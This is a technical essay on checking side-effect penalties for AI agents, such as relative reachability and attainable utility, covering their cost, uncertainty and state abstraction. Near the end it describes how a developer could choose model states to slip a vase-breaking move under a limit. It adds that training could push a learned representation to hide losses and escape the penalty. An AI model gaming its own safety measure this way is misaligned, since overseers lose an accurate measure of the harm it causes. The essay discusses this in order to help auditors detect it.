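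The certificates are probably the better choice for option-preservation scores. The solver can then change without a new proof, and people have to trust only a small checker, as Dalrymple and colleagues require. A certificate for relative reachability would contain bounds for each target state, and the checker would add up the differences. This takes a lot of computation because there are many targets, but the additional logic is simple. As with the verified solver, the guarantee covers only the model that reaches the checker, not the translation into that model from a higher-level description.

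### Uncertain transition probabilities

A certificate computed for one model does not cover a slightly different one, and transition probabilities estimated from data are never exact. Suppose the estimate for each action puts at most 1 per cent of the probability on the wrong next states. Reachability values lie between 0 and 1, so each step adds at most 0.01 to the error, discounted by how far ahead it occurs. The total error in a reachability value is at most 0.01γ/(1 − γ), which is 0.09 at γ = 0.9. A difference between two values could be off by up to 0.18. At γ = 0.996, the bound on the error in a single value is 2.49, which is uninformative because the value must already lie between 0 and 1.

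A verifier can get better bounds by working with the whole set of plausible models, but the formulas for bounding the penalty then lose precision because they take the highest possible value at the baseline and the lowest at the current state. These values may come from different models, although only one model can be true.

Suppose the target lies behind a gate that the robot can try only once, and the gate opens with an unknown probability *p* between 0.2 and 0.8. From the baseline state the robot can try it immediately, so reachability is 0.9*p*. After its latest action the robot is one step further away, so reachability is 0.81*p*. The loss is therefore 0.09*p*, at most 0.072. Bounding the two values separately gives 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.81 × 0.2 = 0.558, nearly eight times as much, because it uses *p* = 0.8 for the baseline and *p* = 0.2 after the action, even though *p* is the same in both.

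Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, analyse the same problem for a new policy that must do at least as well as an existing one. The standard test requires the new policy's worst result across the models to be at least as good as the old policy's best. This is too strict, and if the models differ enough, even the old policy fails when compared with itself. In one of their examples, the new policy earns 3 in one model and 1 in the other, while the old policy earns 2 and 1. The test rejects the new policy because its worst result, 1, is below the old policy's best, 2, even though the new policy does at least as well in both models.

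Petrik and colleagues therefore compare both policies in the same model and search for the one where the difference is least favourable. They prove that this problem is NP-hard, so an efficient exact method for all cases is unlikely. The proof does not transfer directly to relative reachability, because it concerns two policies from the same starting point, while relative reachability compares the best policies from two states. The difficulty is similar, however, because changing one probability can affect both sides of the difference.

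Their problem becomes easy when the transition probabilities under the old policy are known exactly, because the old policy's result is then a fixed number. This exception is less useful for option preservation. Knowing exactly what happens when the agent does nothing would determine the baseline state, but what the agent could reach from that state depends on all its other actions.

If only a few quantities are uncertain, the verifier can divide their range into pieces, bound the difference separately on each piece and take the largest result. With six pieces for *p*, the bound in the gate example falls from 0.558 to 0.153. With 60 pieces it is 0.080, close to the true maximum of 0.072. Each additional unknown multiplies the number of pieces.

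This requires a parametric model, in which the same unknown *p* can appear in several places. An interval model gives only a range for each transition probability, so it can't express that two gates share the same mechanism. *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs* (2026) addresses verification for parametric models, and *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) addresses it for interval models.

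In the 2026 research agenda discussed earlier, Delgrange proposes extending safe policy improvement to agents that are still learning. Such an agent would keep a set of models consistent with its data and change its policy only if the new one were better under all of them. Delgrange notes that existing methods need extensive data and do not scale to general state spaces. For an option-preservation specification, the comparison would have to use the same model on both sides, or the agent could fail the specification because of losses that no single model predicts.

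### The convergence theorem for attainable utility

Turner and colleagues prove in *Conservative Agency* that if an agent learns its auxiliary values by Q-learning, a standard trial-and-error method, then the penalty, the penalised reward and the values based on that reward all converge with probability 1. The theorem assumes a finite model, unlimited exploration and learning rates that shrink on a suitable schedule. It gives no rate of convergence and no error bound after any finite number of episodes, so a verifier can't use it to determine whether the values are accurate enough when training stops.

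The experiments don't meet the theorem's conditions either. They used a constant learning rate of 1, but the theorem requires the squares of the learning rates to have a finite sum. A constant rate of 1 can still work when every action has a predictable result, as in most small gridworlds. With random transitions, each update would replace the old estimate with one based on the latest outcome, so the values would keep fluctuating.

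A verifier can still use one step of the proof, which shows that if every auxiliary value is within ε of its true value, PENALTY is off by at most 2ε times the number of auxiliary rewards. With the paper's 30 rewards, an error of 0.01 in each value can change PENALTY by at most 0.6. A verifier can't get ε from the theorem, but with an explicit model it can find a suitable value by applying one exact sweep to the learned values.

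If the sweep changes no learned value by more than ε, adding ε/(1 − γ) to every value gives an upper bound. The new values satisfy the Bellman inequality because the sweep raises the original values by at most ε and multiplies the added constant by γ. Subtracting the same amount gives a lower bound. At γ = 0.996 and with auxiliary rewards between 0 and 1, a largest change of 0.01 gives bounds 2.5 above and below each learned value, on a scale that runs to 250. If the auxiliary values are near the top of that scale, the penalty ratio is uncertain by about 0.02, which is small enough to check a limit of 0.1 for many actions. The agent can therefore learn its values by any method, provided the verifier has the transition probabilities and can run one sweep over every state for each auxiliary reward.

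## What the computation costs

The check that needs the least computation so far is a single sweep over values that a learner has already supplied. Even this sweep has to visit every state once for each state, task or reward function that the measure tracks. Whether a verifier can feasibly check a bound therefore depends on how many states the model has and how many separate problems the verifier has to solve over them.

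### Counting problems and values

Probabilistic model checkers are programs that compute probabilities and expected rewards in models such as MDPs. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) notes that many queries, such as one for the highest probability of reaching a target, return a value for every starting state. Solving one such query therefore gives the reachability of one target from every state. Relative reachability averages over all targets, so in general it requires solving |S| queries to get |S|² values, one for each ordered pair of states, which makes 36 values for the six-state vase model.

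Attainable utility requires solving one problem for each auxiliary reward. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner and colleagues present this as an advantage over relative reachability and expect their method to scale fairly smoothly. They used 30 random rewards by default, but found that five were enough.

The future-task measure requires solving one problem per task, which again means |S| problems if every state is the goal of one task. A baseline adds computation when transitions are random, because the joint value depends on how likely each agent is to reach the goal after each number of steps. At γ = 0.9, keeping the error below 0.01 requires storing 44 of these probabilities for each state, while the other measures store one value.

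The number of states grows quickly with the detail of the model. A model with *n* independent yes-or-no features has 2ⁿ states and 4ⁿ ordered pairs:

| Features | States | Values for 30 auxiliary rewards | Ordered pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 30,720 | 1 million |
| 20 | 1 million | 31 million | 1.1 trillion |
| 30 | 1.1 billion | 32 billion | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ |

Suppose a program needs one second per target in the model with 20 features. It needs 30 seconds for 30 auxiliary rewards and 12 days for all the targets of relative reachability. Adding ten features multiplies the number of targets by about a thousand and the time for each by at least a thousand. The auxiliary rewards would then take about nine hours, and relative reachability about 35,000 years.

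Even simple systems can have many states. Volk and colleagues use the example of First Orchard, a children's board game in which the players try to pick all the fruit from four trees before a raven arrives. Their model of the game has 22,469 states, and so about 505 million ordered pairs of states.

### Explicit lists and compact descriptions

If the model is an explicit list of states and transitions, each problem is tractable. For MDPs with a limited number of steps, *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2013) cites a 1987 result by Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis that deciding whether some policy can earn a given expected total reward is P-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable in polynomial time. Without a step limit, reachability can still be solved in polynomial time as a linear program, as Hartmanns, Junges and colleagues (2026) explain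 in *The Revised Practitioner's Guide to MDP Model Checking Algorithms*. Most tools nevertheless use variants of value iteration, which can take exponential time. Discounting prevents this when γ and the precision are fixed, because the number of sweeps then has a limit that doesn't depend on the number of states.

People usually describe a world model by its variables and the rules for changing them rather than by listing its states, and the number of states is exponential in the length of that description. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) shows that computing the value of an MDP described this way is EXP-hard, so no algorithm can solve every case in time polynomial in the length of the description. The paper extends the result to approximations within a fixed additive error, but that proof uses rewards that grow doubly exponentially,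 so it does not show that a score between 0 and 1 is equally hard to approximate. Both results are worst-case, and a model with a regular structure can be much easier to solve.

All of this assumes the agent can see the whole state. If it can't, the step-limited problem becomes PSPACE-complete, which probably rules out a polynomial-time algorithm, and Volk and colleagues note that verification in general becomes undecidable. Assuming full visibility anyway gives only an upper bound on what the agent can reach. In a version of First Orchard where another player secretly steals fruit before the game, the best winning probability is 0.666 with full knowledge of the trees and 0.660 without it. To bound lost options, the verifier also needs a lower bound on what the agent can reach from the current state, so it would have to find a policy that uses only what the agent can observe.

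### The Soko-coin levels

In their relative reachability paper, Krakovna and colleagues concede that the exact measure is intractable beyond gridworlds because it requires computing reachability between all pairs of states. Their 2020 paper on future tasks shows how soon an exact method can fail, using two levels based on Sokoban. Soko-coin-2 has two boxes and two coins, and Soko-coin-3 has three of each. The agent has to collect every coin, and it can do so faster by pushing boxes into places it can't get them out of.

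The agent with exact task values caused no side effects on Soko-coin-2, but the exact method ran out of memory on Soko-coin-3. Only the task values were exact, because Krakovna and colleagues estimated the bonus from a sample of 10 tasks.

The alternative was the neural network from the Vase and Box tests, a type known as a goal-conditioned value function. The starting state and the goal state each pass through their own small network with 30 hidden units and five outputs. The program multiplies the two sets of outputs pairwise, adds the products, and converts the sum into a number between 0 and 1. After each move, it updates the estimates for 10 goals drawn from a store of 100 states that the agent has encountered. This took 0.2 seconds per episode on the Soko-coin levels. The average number of side effects per episode was:

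| Level | No bonus | Exact values | Neural network | Network as a share of no bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase | 1 | 0 | 0.12 | 12% |
| Box | 1 | 0 | 0.22 | 22% |
| Soko-coin-2 | 2 | 0 | 0.53 | 27% |
| Soko-coin-3 | 3 | out of memory | 1.04 | 35% |

The network did worst on the level where the exact method was unavailable, but the four levels differ in more than size, so they can't establish a trend. Approximation error may not explain the whole gap, because the network agents used a lower discount factor (0.95 instead of 0.99), had a bonus weight that allowed them to lose up to 10 per cent of the task reward, and trained for a tenth as many episodes on Soko-coin-2.

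The network's estimates come with no error bound. A verifier could still check them with one exact sweep, as it could with values from Q-learning. To keep the error in the score within 0.1 at γ = 0.95, the sweep must not change any estimate by more than 0.0025, even in states the agent never met in training. With the network, the verifier would not have to store the values or run many sweeps, but it would still have to check every state for every goal.

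### Savings that keep the guarantee

Soko-coin-3 should be easier for a verifier than it was for the learning agent. On a board with 20 free squares, for example, a level with two boxes and two coins has at most 13,680 states, and one with three of each has at most 155,040. A table with eight bytes for each ordered pair of states would take 1.5 gigabytes for the smaller level and 192 gigabytes for the larger. The 2018 implementation of relative reachability keeps such a table for the states the agent has visited, because any newly discovered move may shorten the route between two of them. If the future-task agent stored its values in the same way, that would explain why it ran out of memory.

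A verifier has all the moves from the start, so in a deterministic model it can find the shortest route from a state to every goal with a single outward search. The reachability of a goal *N* steps away is then γᴺ. Scoring one step of the policy takes one search from the current state and one from the baseline state. A 20-step episode therefore takes 40 searches, whatever the number of goals, and each search uses about a megabyte to store the distances on the 20-square board. Inaction rollouts add a search for each further state they pass through. The count of |S|² pairs therefore greatly overstates the computation needed to check one policy in a deterministic model.

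With random transitions, this shortcut fails because the best response to an accident can depend on the goal. The verifier then has to solve each goal separately. It can solve them one at a time and add each loss to a running total, so its memory use grows with |S| instead of |S|².

A cheaper test can often avoid most of these problems. From its current state *s*, the agent could always try to return to the baseline state *s′* and then continue to any goal *x*. Its reachability is therefore at least

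R(s; x) ≥ R(s; s′) · R(s′; x)

The loss for *x* is then at most (1 − R(s; s′)) · R(s′; x). Since R(s′; x) is never above 1, averaging over all goals gives

RR(s; s′) ≤ 1 − R(s; s′)

The right-hand side is the unreachability score, so solving one problem bounds the loss over all goals together. In the vase model, the first step of the detour has an unreachability of 0.1, which proves that its relative reachability is within a limit of 0.1 (the actual value is 0.045). For the direct move the bound is 1, which is too high to show whether the move is within the limit. A verifier could use this test on every step that the agent can easily reverse and save the full calculation for the rest.

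The verifier can also skip computing scores for states that the policy never visits, but it has to keep those states in the model because reachability depends on what other policies could do. A robot that takes the detour never reaches any of the three states with a broken vase, but they still count as goals. If the measure counts only losses, the verifier can leave out goals that are unreachable from the baseline state, because they contribute exactly 0.

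The specification has to define which states the average covers, because PRISM builds only the states reachable from the model's initial states. If the vase is already broken at the start, PRISM leaves out three of the six states, and the score for walking from A to C doubles from 0.017 to 0.033.

Krakovna and colleagues suggest computing relative reachability over a set of representative states. A verifier can prove an exact bound for such a subset, but that bound barely constrains the full average. If it checks 1,000 of a million equally weighted goals, the others could add as much as 0.999 to the score. If the specification weights the goals unequally and the checked goals carry 99 per cent of the weight, the others can add at most 0.01. Choosing goals at random gives a statistical estimate of the full average instead of a proof.

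Lower precision also saves time but makes the result less accurate. When Volk and colleagues relaxed Storm's precision setting from 10⁻⁶ to 0.1, the computed probability of winning First Orchard fell from 0.631 to 0.582. Such an error is acceptable only if the solver reports sound upper and lower bounds. Merging states that behave alike reduced the same model by 95 per cent, but it can also change what counts as a lost option.

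### Decision diagrams

Symbolic methods store the model as a decision diagram, a graph in which each node tests one variable and identical parts appear only once. For First Orchard, Storm needs 946 nodes to represent 44,954 transitions.

In a favourable case, a diagram can represent reachability between every pair of states. One example is a model that consists only of 20 vases, which the agent can break in any order but never repair. State *y* is reachable from state *x* unless some vase is broken in *x* and intact in *y*. A diagram can test this with two nodes per vase, one for *x* and one for *y*, so 40 nodes replace a table of 1.1 trillion pairs. A program can also count the reachable states directly from the diagram, which gives the exact undiscounted relative reachability score.

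The order of the tests greatly affects the diagram's size. If the diagram tests all 20 vases in *x* before any in *y*, it needs a separate branch for each combination of broken vases, and so more than a million nodes. According to PRISM's guidance, closely related variables should be kept together, but no rule gives the best order in general.

Diagrams also work badly for storing many distinct numbers. Undiscounted reachability in a deterministic model is always 0 or 1, and discounting adds only powers of γ. With random transitions, almost every state can have a different value. PRISM's default engine therefore stores the model as a diagram but the values as an ordinary list. The list takes about 75 megabytes for ten million states.

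### Size limits of current tools

PRISM has four main engines, which differ in how they store the model and the values. PRISM's *Computation engines* page describes their trade-offs, and Klein (2018), in *Explicit engine*, a post on PRISM's discussion forum, gives a range for the one that lists every state. The approximate limits on a typical PC are:

| Engine | Model stored as | Values stored as | States | Yes-or-no features |
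|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | list | list | 1 to 10 million | 20 to 23 |
| Sparse | list | list | 1 to 10 million | 20 to 23 |
| Hybrid (default) | diagram | list | 10 to 100 million | 23 to 26 |
| Fully symbolic | diagram | diagram | up to 10 to 100 billion in some case studies | 33 to 36 |

The machine-checked solver by Kohlen and colleagues handled problems similar in size to those the default engine handled. The fully symbolic figures come from unusually regular models and aren't a reliable guide to other models. *UMB* (Andriushchenko, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2026) reports that today's tools very often list states and transitions explicitly in memory. UMB is a file format for such lists that lets one tool explore a model once and pass the result to several solvers, which can check different properties in parallel. An option-preservation measure would suit this arrangement because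 each goal is a separate problem.

These limits apply to a single query, and relative reachability with random transitions may need a separate query for every state. A designer could put all the goals into one query by adding a second copy of the variables that records the goal and never changes. But 20 features would then produce 1.1 trillion states, more than the largest case studies in the table have.

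If the program lists the values for one goal at a time, doubling the computer's memory makes room for only one more yes-or-no feature. A kitchen with 30 objects, each either in its place or not, has about ten times as many states as PRISM's default engine can normally handle.

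## How grouping states changes what counts as lost

A kitchen with too many states to list might still fit into memory as a state abstraction, a coarser model that treats several detailed states as one. Relative reachability is unusually sensitive to how states are grouped because the score is an average over the model's states. A coarser or finer grouping changes both the sum of the losses and the number of states it is divided by.

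### Shard patterns

Without discounting, the direct move from A to B in the six-state vase model scores 0.5. If the modeller leaves out the vase, only the three positions remain, and the same move scores 0.

Adding detail also changes the score. Suppose the modeller distinguishes ten patterns of shards, and no action can change the pattern once the vase has broken. The model then has 33 states: three positions with an intact vase, and three more for each pattern. The score for the same move now depends on what determines the pattern.

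- If the vase always breaks in the same way, the other nine patterns were never reachable, so the robot can't lose them. It loses only the three intact states and scores 3/33 = 0.09.
- If the pattern is random, the robot could have reached each one with probability 0.1. It now has no chance of reaching the nine that did not occur, which account for 27 states. This adds 2.7 to the loss, for a score of 5.7/33 = 0.17.
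- If the robot can choose the pattern by the way it hits the vase, it could have reached all 33 states and can now reach only three. The score is 30/33 = 0.91.

With more patterns, the three cases move further apart:

| Shard patterns in the model | Always the same one | Random | Robot chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.99 |

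A specification that limits the score to 0.1 forbids the move in the six-state model. With ten patterns, it permits the move if the vase always breaks the same way, and with a hundred, it also permits the move if the pattern is random. The vase's owner is no better off in either case. A tool like PRISM, which leaves out states unreachable from the start, would bring the first column back to 0.5 but would not change the second, because every random pattern is reachable.

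Some added detail doesn't affect the score. If the kitchen has a lamp that the robot can always switch on and off, the model has twelve states, the move makes six of them unreachable, and the score stays at 0.5. But detail that exists only before or only after the vase breaks distorts the score. If the robot could switch between ten flower arrangements while the vase was intact, the score would rise to 0.91.

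Krakovna and colleagues wanted a measure that doesn't define disruptions by predefined features of the state, and they consider methods that rely on such features not general enough. But whoever writes an explicit world model has to choose its variables, and that choice determines how many states are on each side of a break.

### Sound abstraction

The guaranteed-safe AI framework has a formal condition for when a coarse model is faithful to a detailed one. In the definition that Dalrymple and colleagues use, *f* describes how the detailed states change. A sound abstraction consists of a set of abstract states, a relation *a* that links detailed states to abstract ones, and a rule *g* for how the abstract states change, such that

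f ∘ a ⪯ a ∘ g

The formula means that every abstract state obtained by taking a detailed step and then translating the result must also be obtainable by translating first and then taking an abstract step. The coarse model therefore allows everything that can really happen, and possibly more.

The three-position model satisfies this condition, because it predicts the robot's position perfectly. A sound abstraction can therefore still miss the broken vase entirely.

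Dalrymple and colleagues also require the world model to be detailed enough to express the specification. Nobody can write a rule such as "the vase stays intact" in a model that has no vase, so this requirement exposes the omission. But relative reachability can be computed in any model, even one with a single state, so it meets the requirement even when the vase is missing.

### May reach and must reach

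A model that allows too much is safe for checking a rule such as "the robot never enters the laboratory", because if the robot can't enter in the model, it can't enter in reality. But an upper bound on lost options, as before, needs a high estimate of the options at the baseline and a low estimate of those at the current state. Extra possibilities are therefore safe in the baseline estimate but can hide a loss in the current one.

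Suppose the modeller merges only two of the six states, "B, intact" and "B, broken", which leaves five groups. A sound abstraction must allow for both conditions of the vase whenever the robot is at B. In the abstract model, the robot can therefore break the vase on its way to B and leave for C with the vase intact. Every group appears reachable after the direct move, so the calculated loss is 0.

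The verifier therefore needs two kinds of transition. Larsen and Thomsen's modal transition systems, which *Labelled transition systems as a Stone space* describes, mark each transition as one a finished system may have or must have, and every must-transition is also a may-transition. *Abstract Model Repair* (2015) uses a similar model, in which checking a property can return "undefined" as well as true or false. *Scalable Verification of Strategy Logic through Three-valued Abstraction* (2023) applies the distinction to questions about what agents can bring about, and reachability is a question of this kind.

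With probabilities, the two kinds of transition become two numbers. The may-value of a goal assumes that every uncertainty about the members of a group resolves in the agent's favour, and the must-value assumes that it resolves against the agent. With *n* groups, a sound upper bound on the loss is

(1/n) · Σ_G max(R_may(s′; G) − R_must(s; G), 0)

After the direct move, the robot is in the merged group at B. From there it may be able to reach "A, intact" and "C, intact", but in the worst case it can't, so their must-values are 0. It can certainly reach the other three groups. The bound on the loss is therefore 2/5 = 0.4.

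This is a correct bound for the five groups but not for the six detailed states, whose true score is 0.5. The coarse model can't show whether the robot is able to reach "B, intact" in particular, or "B, broken". To bound the detailed score, the verifier has to count both as possible losses:

| Grouping | Bound, averaged over groups | Bound, averaged over the six states |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
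| The two states at B merged | 0.4 | 0.67 |
| Intact and broken merged at every position | 0 | 1 |

In the last row, the first bound fails to detect the broken vase, and the second doesn't rule anything out. So separating "may" from "must" protects only goals that can be defined in terms of the groups.

Schmidt, Weininger and colleagues compare three ways to build the coarse model in *Property-driven Causal Abstractions for Markov Decision Processes* (2026). In one of their examples, a group contains two states, and the same action leads to a particular next state with probability 0.1 from one and 0 from the other. The first method averages the probabilities to 0.05. The second stores the interval from 0 to 0.1. The third is a game in which an opponent picks a state from the group before the agent picks its action. They prove that the interval and game methods always enclose the true reachability,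 whereas the averaged value can be too high or too low.

Averaging gives an absurd result in the vase model. If the merged group at B counts as half intact and half broken, walking from B to C produces an intact vase half the time, so a robot that has broken the vase can walk back and forth between B and C until the vase is whole again. Every group therefore has a reachability of 1, and the average loss is 0.

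The interval and game methods at least show when a grouping is too coarse, because the gap between their two values widens. *Probabilistic Abstractions with Arbitrary Domains* (2011) gives an example where a coarse game bounds a maximum probability only between 0.01 and 1, because the two players together can follow paths that don't exist in the original. A more precise abstraction gives exactly 0.01.

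Finding good groups is harder for option preservation than for an ordinary property. Schmidt and colleagues choose groups to suit one property at a time, such as whether an electric taxi's battery will run out. Their taxi grouping ignores whether the passenger is on board, because that doesn't affect the battery. Relative reachability treats every state as a goal, including states that differ only in the passenger's location, so a grouping that suits one goal can hide the loss of another. The method Schmidt and colleagues use also has to analyse the whole detailed model before grouping its states, although they found that groupings from small models often carry over to larger ones.

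### Bisimulation

Some states behave so similarly that merging them does no harm. Under bisimulation, two states belong in the same group if every action gives the same immediate reward in both and the same probability of moving into each group. *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes* (Ferns, Panangaden and Precup, 2012) describes how a program can find the groups. The program starts with all states in one group, splits any group whose members differ in these rewards or probabilities, and repeats until no group needs splitting.

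The result depends on which rewards the program uses. Ferns and colleagues give an example with four states and no rewards, in which all four are bisimilar and the model reduces to a single state. If the only reward in the vase model is for arriving at B, the vase affects neither the reward nor the robot's movements. The intact and broken versions of each position are then grouped together, so the coarsest model that is exact for the task doesn't record whether the vase is broken.

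A verifier can avoid this by starting from labels instead of the task reward. If the labels record the robot's position and whether the vase is intact, the program merges the ten shard patterns at each position and turns the 33-state model back into the six-state one. Reachability is then the same in both models, with or without discounting, for any goal made up of whole groups, such as "robot at B, vase broken", because the agent can match from any state in a group whatever it can do from another.

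Grouping states also preserves attainable utility if each auxiliary reward is constant within every group. A reward for an intact vase, for example, doesn't depend on where the shards lie. With the two auxiliary rewards used earlier, the direct move therefore scores 0.547 whether the model includes one shard pattern or a thousand.

This protection does not extend to goals that distinguish between states in the same group. If the vase has broken in pattern 3, the robot can no longer reach the state "at B, pattern 7", even though it can still reach the group containing that state.

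A plain average over states also fails because merging states changes the weights. The vase is broken in 30 of the 33 states in the larger model, but in only three of the six states in the smaller one. A tool that automatically merges states before the verifier takes the average would raise the score from 0.17 to 0.5, even if its reachability values were all correct.

The remedy is to fix the goals and their weights independently of the model. If a specification uses the six groups as goals and gives each a weight of 1/6, the direct move scores 0.5 in both models, whatever determines the shard pattern. If it weights each group by the number of detailed states it contains, the move scores 3/33 = 0.09 in both models. Neither version reproduces the 0.17 or the 0.91, because those scores include the loss of individual patterns within a group.

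### Error bounds for approximate merging

Ferns and colleagues note that exact bisimulation is fragile, because transition probabilities usually come from estimates and a tiny change in one of them can stop two states from being bisimilar. They replace the yes-or-no relation with a distance that is 0 for bisimilar states and grows smoothly as rewards and transition probabilities diverge. The distance also bounds the difference between two states' optimal values.

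Distances of this kind were mostly limited to discounted problems until *Game-Theoretic Foundations for Undiscounted Bisimulation Metrics* (Zurek, Chen and Hanna, 2026) redefined them using a game. A challenger chooses one of two states and an action there. A matcher answers with an action in the other state and pairs up the possible next states. Each round adds the difference in reward to a running total, and play continues from the next pair. The distance is the total when both sides play optimally. It bounds the difference between the two states' optimal total rewards, provided those rewards are finite.

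Undiscounted reachability is such a total, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal the first time. So for each goal, the loss is at most the distance between the baseline state and the current state. But this distance can be infinite, and then it doesn't limit the loss.

Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, give an explicit bound for a coarse model that averages over its groups. If the optimal values of every action differ by at most ε between any two states in a group, the coarse model's values are within

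ε/(1 − γ)

of the true ones, whatever weights the averaging uses. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, each reachability is off by at most 0.1 and the relative reachability score by at most 0.2. As with uncertain transition probabilities, the bound is useless at γ = 0.996, where it reaches 2.5.

The bound is consistent with the finding by Schmidt and colleagues that averaging guarantees nothing, because their result covers arbitrary groups. For the two states at B, the bound is too loose to be useful. With γ = 0.9, the robot can reach "C, intact" with a value of 0.9 from one state and 0 from the other, so ε is at least 0.9 and the error bound is at least 9.

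There is a practical difficulty as well. To confirm that the values within a group are close, the verifier needs the detailed values for every goal, which are what the coarse model was supposed to make unnecessary. In their experiments, Abel and colleagues solved the detailed model first and then merged its states. They also analyse a criterion that compares only rewards and transition probabilities, but its guarantee is much weaker. The reward lost by following the coarse model's best policy is then at most

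2ε · (1 + γ(|S| − 1)) / (1 − γ)³

For 33 states, ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, this comes to 596, although no policy can earn more than 10.

Experiments suggest that the error may also appear suddenly. In a taxi task with 626 states, increasing ε to about 0.02 made little difference, but beyond that the value of the resulting policy fell sharply. The researchers attribute this to the task having a single goal, since an agent that can't make one crucial distinction may never reach the goal and so earn nothing. In a randomly generated model with many near-optimal policies, the value declined gradually. Relative reachability consists entirely of single-goal tasks, so a small increase in ε could distort many of its terms at once.

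### Who sets the level of detail

Dalrymple and colleagues rank approaches to world models from level 0 to level 5. A trained black-box simulator is at level 1, causal models fully audited by human experts are at level 3, and models verified as sound abstractions of physical law are at level 4. They acknowledge that a more abstract model can make verification easier but predictions less accurate.

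A score based on lost options can miss a loss even when the model behind it predicts accurately. The three-position model would qualify for level 4 if somebody verified its predictions of the robot's movements, but a score computed from it would still assign no loss to the broken vase. An audit therefore has to check which differences the model leaves out as well as the predictions it makes.

A developer who wanted approval for a robot could exploit this without making any false predictions. Leaving out the vase reduces the score for breaking it to 0. Listing ten shard patterns when only one can occur reduces the score to 0.09, just under a limit of 0.1.

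An auditor could prevent the second trick by fixing the labels first, then merging the model into its coarsest bisimulation and averaging over the reachable groups. The score would then be 0.5 regardless of the number of shard patterns. The first trick is harder to catch because nothing in the model shows that a vase is missing. The auditor would have to compare the list of labels with the actual kitchen.

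An agent that learns its own world model could hide losses without anyone intending it. Zurek and colleagues explain that much research on learned representations tries to separate what is relevant to the task from redundant variables and nuisance information. For a robot rewarded only for reaching B, the vase is nuisance information. If the designer computes the side-effects penalty from such a representation, breaking the vase incurs no penalty. And if training adjusts the representation to increase the reward minus the penalty, it will favour merging the states where the vase is intact with those where it is broken, because this removes the penalty.

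Delgrange describes abstraction as a contract between the learned model and the environment, and argues that this contract needs continuous maintenance. Existing estimates of abstraction error are conservative and often assume fixed data or a fully explored environment. In Delgrange's example, a warehouse robot trained in the main corridor finds a shortcut it has rarely visited. Its model predicts the shortcut is safe, but forklifts the robot has never encountered also use it. Delgrange proposes updating the error estimates as new data arrives, so a verifier can mark such routes as uncertified.

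That would help with places the agent hasn't explored, but not with the vase. If the error estimate covers only positions and task rewards, the three-position model has no error to detect, however often the robot passes the broken vase. The designer could require the learned model to predict a set of labels that the agent's training can't alter, including whether the vase is intact. Merging intact with broken would then show up as a prediction error, but someone would have to think of the vase when choosing the labels.

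## Choosing the states, tasks or rewards to preserve

Even if the world model includes the vase, breaking it affects the score only by changing how attainable the states, tasks or reward functions in the auxiliary set are. Proposals for this set range from every state in the model to a few tasks that people have listed. Changing the set can move the score for the same damage from almost 0 to 0.5 or more.

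### Every state, with equal weight

Relative reachability gives every state the same weight, so the designer doesn't have to decide in advance which features of a room matter. The future-task measure also weights every state equally, but by a different argument. In their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues reduce the problem of defining side effects to the simpler one of defining possible future tasks, and then make every state the goal of one equally likely task. If the only task were returning to the starting state, the measure would be the reversibility bonus that failed on the Box level.

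When all states are weighted equally, each additional broken vase adds half as much to the undiscounted score as the previous one. In a model containing only ten vases, with one state for each of the 1,024 combinations of intact and broken vases, breaking the first scores 0.5 and breaking all ten scores 0.999.

Suppose the designer instead lists ten goals of the form "this vase is intact" and gives each a weight of 0.1. Breaking one vase then scores 0.1 and breaking all ten scores 1. A limit of 0.25 permits two broken vases and forbids three, which the owner can easily understand. But the designer has to list the vases, which the measures were supposed to make unnecessary.

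### Weights learned from people

Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge in the relative reachability paper that people often care much more about some states than others. They suggest giving each state its own weight, which the designer could learn from human feedback.

In the ten-vase model, only one set of state weights gives a score of 0.1 for each broken vase. It assigns 0.1 to each of the ten states in which exactly one vase is intact, and 0 to every other state. Breaking a vase then makes only one state with nonzero weight unreachable, the one in which only that vase is intact.

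Nobody asked to rate the states would choose these weights. Most people would rate the state with all ten vases intact highest, and if that state had all the weight, the score would be 1 as soon as any vase broke, just like unreachability. The weights in this formula have to measure how bad it would be to lose access to a state, rather than how good it would be to be in it. It would be better to ask people how bad it would be to lose a particular vase for good, and to use the answer as the weight for the goal "this vase is intact". For example, if an heirloom has a weight of 0.91 and nine jam jars have 0.01 each, a limit of 0.1 protects the heirloom but lets the robot break every jar.

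Turner and colleagues describe a method by Shah and colleagues that infers what people value from the initial state of the room, without asking them to rate anything. If vases are still standing, people have probably gone out of their way to avoid them, so the agent should too. Krakovna and colleagues find this promising but expect it to cause interference, because it uses the starting state as its baseline. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* cites work by Saisubramanian and colleagues that uses feedback to learn a penalty for side effects.

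Such weights may be unreliable in situations that nobody gave feedback on. Krakovna and colleagues find it unclear how well an agent can use human oversight to learn a general rule for avoiding side effects, and expect this to depend on how varied the supervised situations are.

### Decomposing complex tasks into simple goals

In the 2020 paper on future tasks, each task gives a reward of 1 for reaching its goal state and 0 otherwise. Krakovna and colleagues expect these binary goals to be enough because complex tasks can often be broken down into them. In their example, an agent that avoids breaking two vases can also perform a later task that involves both.

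If the list includes every state and the agent has lost nothing, it can perform any task it could have performed from the baseline, whether or not the task decomposes. The baseline state is on the list, so the agent can return to it and carry on from there. But a specification would normally allow some loss, and the designer may need a shorter list if the model is large. In either case, the argument depends on the task decomposing.

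Decomposition works for the vases because using one doesn't use up the other, but it can fail when tasks share a supply. Suppose a kitchen has two raw eggs, and the list contains the goals "there is a boiled egg" and "there is a fried egg". If the robot drops one egg, it can still reach either goal with the other, so the score is 0. But it can no longer serve both a boiled egg and a fried egg. If each egg can be raw, boiled, fried or broken, the model has 16 states, of which only four are reachable after the robot drops an egg. Averaging over all 16 states would give a loss of 0.75.

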